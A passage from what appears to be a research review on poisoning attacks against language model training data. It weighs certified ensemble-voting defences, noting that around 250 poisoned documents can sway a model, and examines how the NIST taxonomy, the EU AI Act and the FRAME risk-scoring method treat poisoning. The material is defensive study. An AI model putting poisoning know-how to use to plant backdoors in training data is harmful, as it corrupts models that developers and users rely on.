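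| Split the data but keep the model size | 13 billion | 520 million | 260 billion | 1 |
| Give every model a full data set of its own | 13 billion | 260 billion | 130 trillion | 500 |

The first option keeps 20 tokens per parameter, but each model is about 4% the size of the smallest one Souly and colleagues tested. The second gives each model 0.04 tokens per parameter, far too few to train it well. The third needs 500 times as much text, with no document shared between models. All three require running 500 models to generate each token.

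If the number of documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant, the defence becomes more practical as data sets grow. With 26 trillion tokens, each of the 500 models would get 52 billion, enough to train 2.6 billion parameters. These models would still be much weaker than a single model trained on all the data.

A better proof could also reduce the number of models needed. The calculation assumes that a single poisoned document controls a model's vote. This assumption keeps the certificate valid under effects like the one Clarke and colleagues found, but it is probably very pessimistic. If someone could prove that changing a model's vote took at least ten documents, then 250 documents could change at most 25 votes, and 50 unanimous models would be enough. Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved limits of this kind for label flips in some simpler models, but no such proof exists for pretraining.

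### How risk assessments use the evidence

Official guidance and law on poisoning mostly call for controls. The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev et al., 2025) defines the attacks and describes ways to reduce the risk. It is voluntary and requires no particular test or proof. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) point out in *FRAME* that NIST's guidelines leave system owners to decide which risks matter most.

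Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. A developer may need tests to show that these measures work, but the article does not require a proved bound on the harm. It applies to a language model only as part of a high-risk system. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

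FRAME turns published test results into a risk score. It builds on earlier work such as Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, who asked security experts to rank the attributes of attacks and used the rankings to calculate severity. With FRAME, the owner fills in a questionnaire about the system, one type of attacker and the possible harm. For each attack, the method then works as follows:

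1. Score each condition that the attack needs, such as access to the training data, from 0 to 1. Multiply the scores and rescale the result to get the attack's feasibility.
2. Estimate the success rate from published attacks on similar systems.
3. Multiply feasibility by the success rate to get a likelihood, separately for digital and physical versions of the attack, and combine the two.
4. Multiply the combined likelihood by an impact score and by 10, and cap the result at 10.

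If a digital attack has a feasibility of 0.8 and a published success rate of 50%, its likelihood is 0.4. If the physical version has a likelihood of 0.1, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.46. With an impact score of 0.5, the risk is 2.3 out of 10. The paper's impact formula appears to be wrong as printed, because it gives a lower score for more severe harm and the text describes the opposite.

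The answers to the questionnaire can matter more than the attack data. The method multiplies the conditions together, so an owner who believes the attacker cannot tamper with the training data will get a poisoning risk of zero. Graf and colleagues' estimates suggest that this belief is often wrong for models trained on web text.

The success rates have weaknesses too. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract them from research papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. More than half the papers concern computer vision. When FRAME finds no exact match for a system, it uses a weighted average of looser matches, so the score for a language model could be based partly on attacks against other kinds of model. The method is useful for deciding which known attacks to address first, but no part of the score is an upper bound on what an attacker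 could do.
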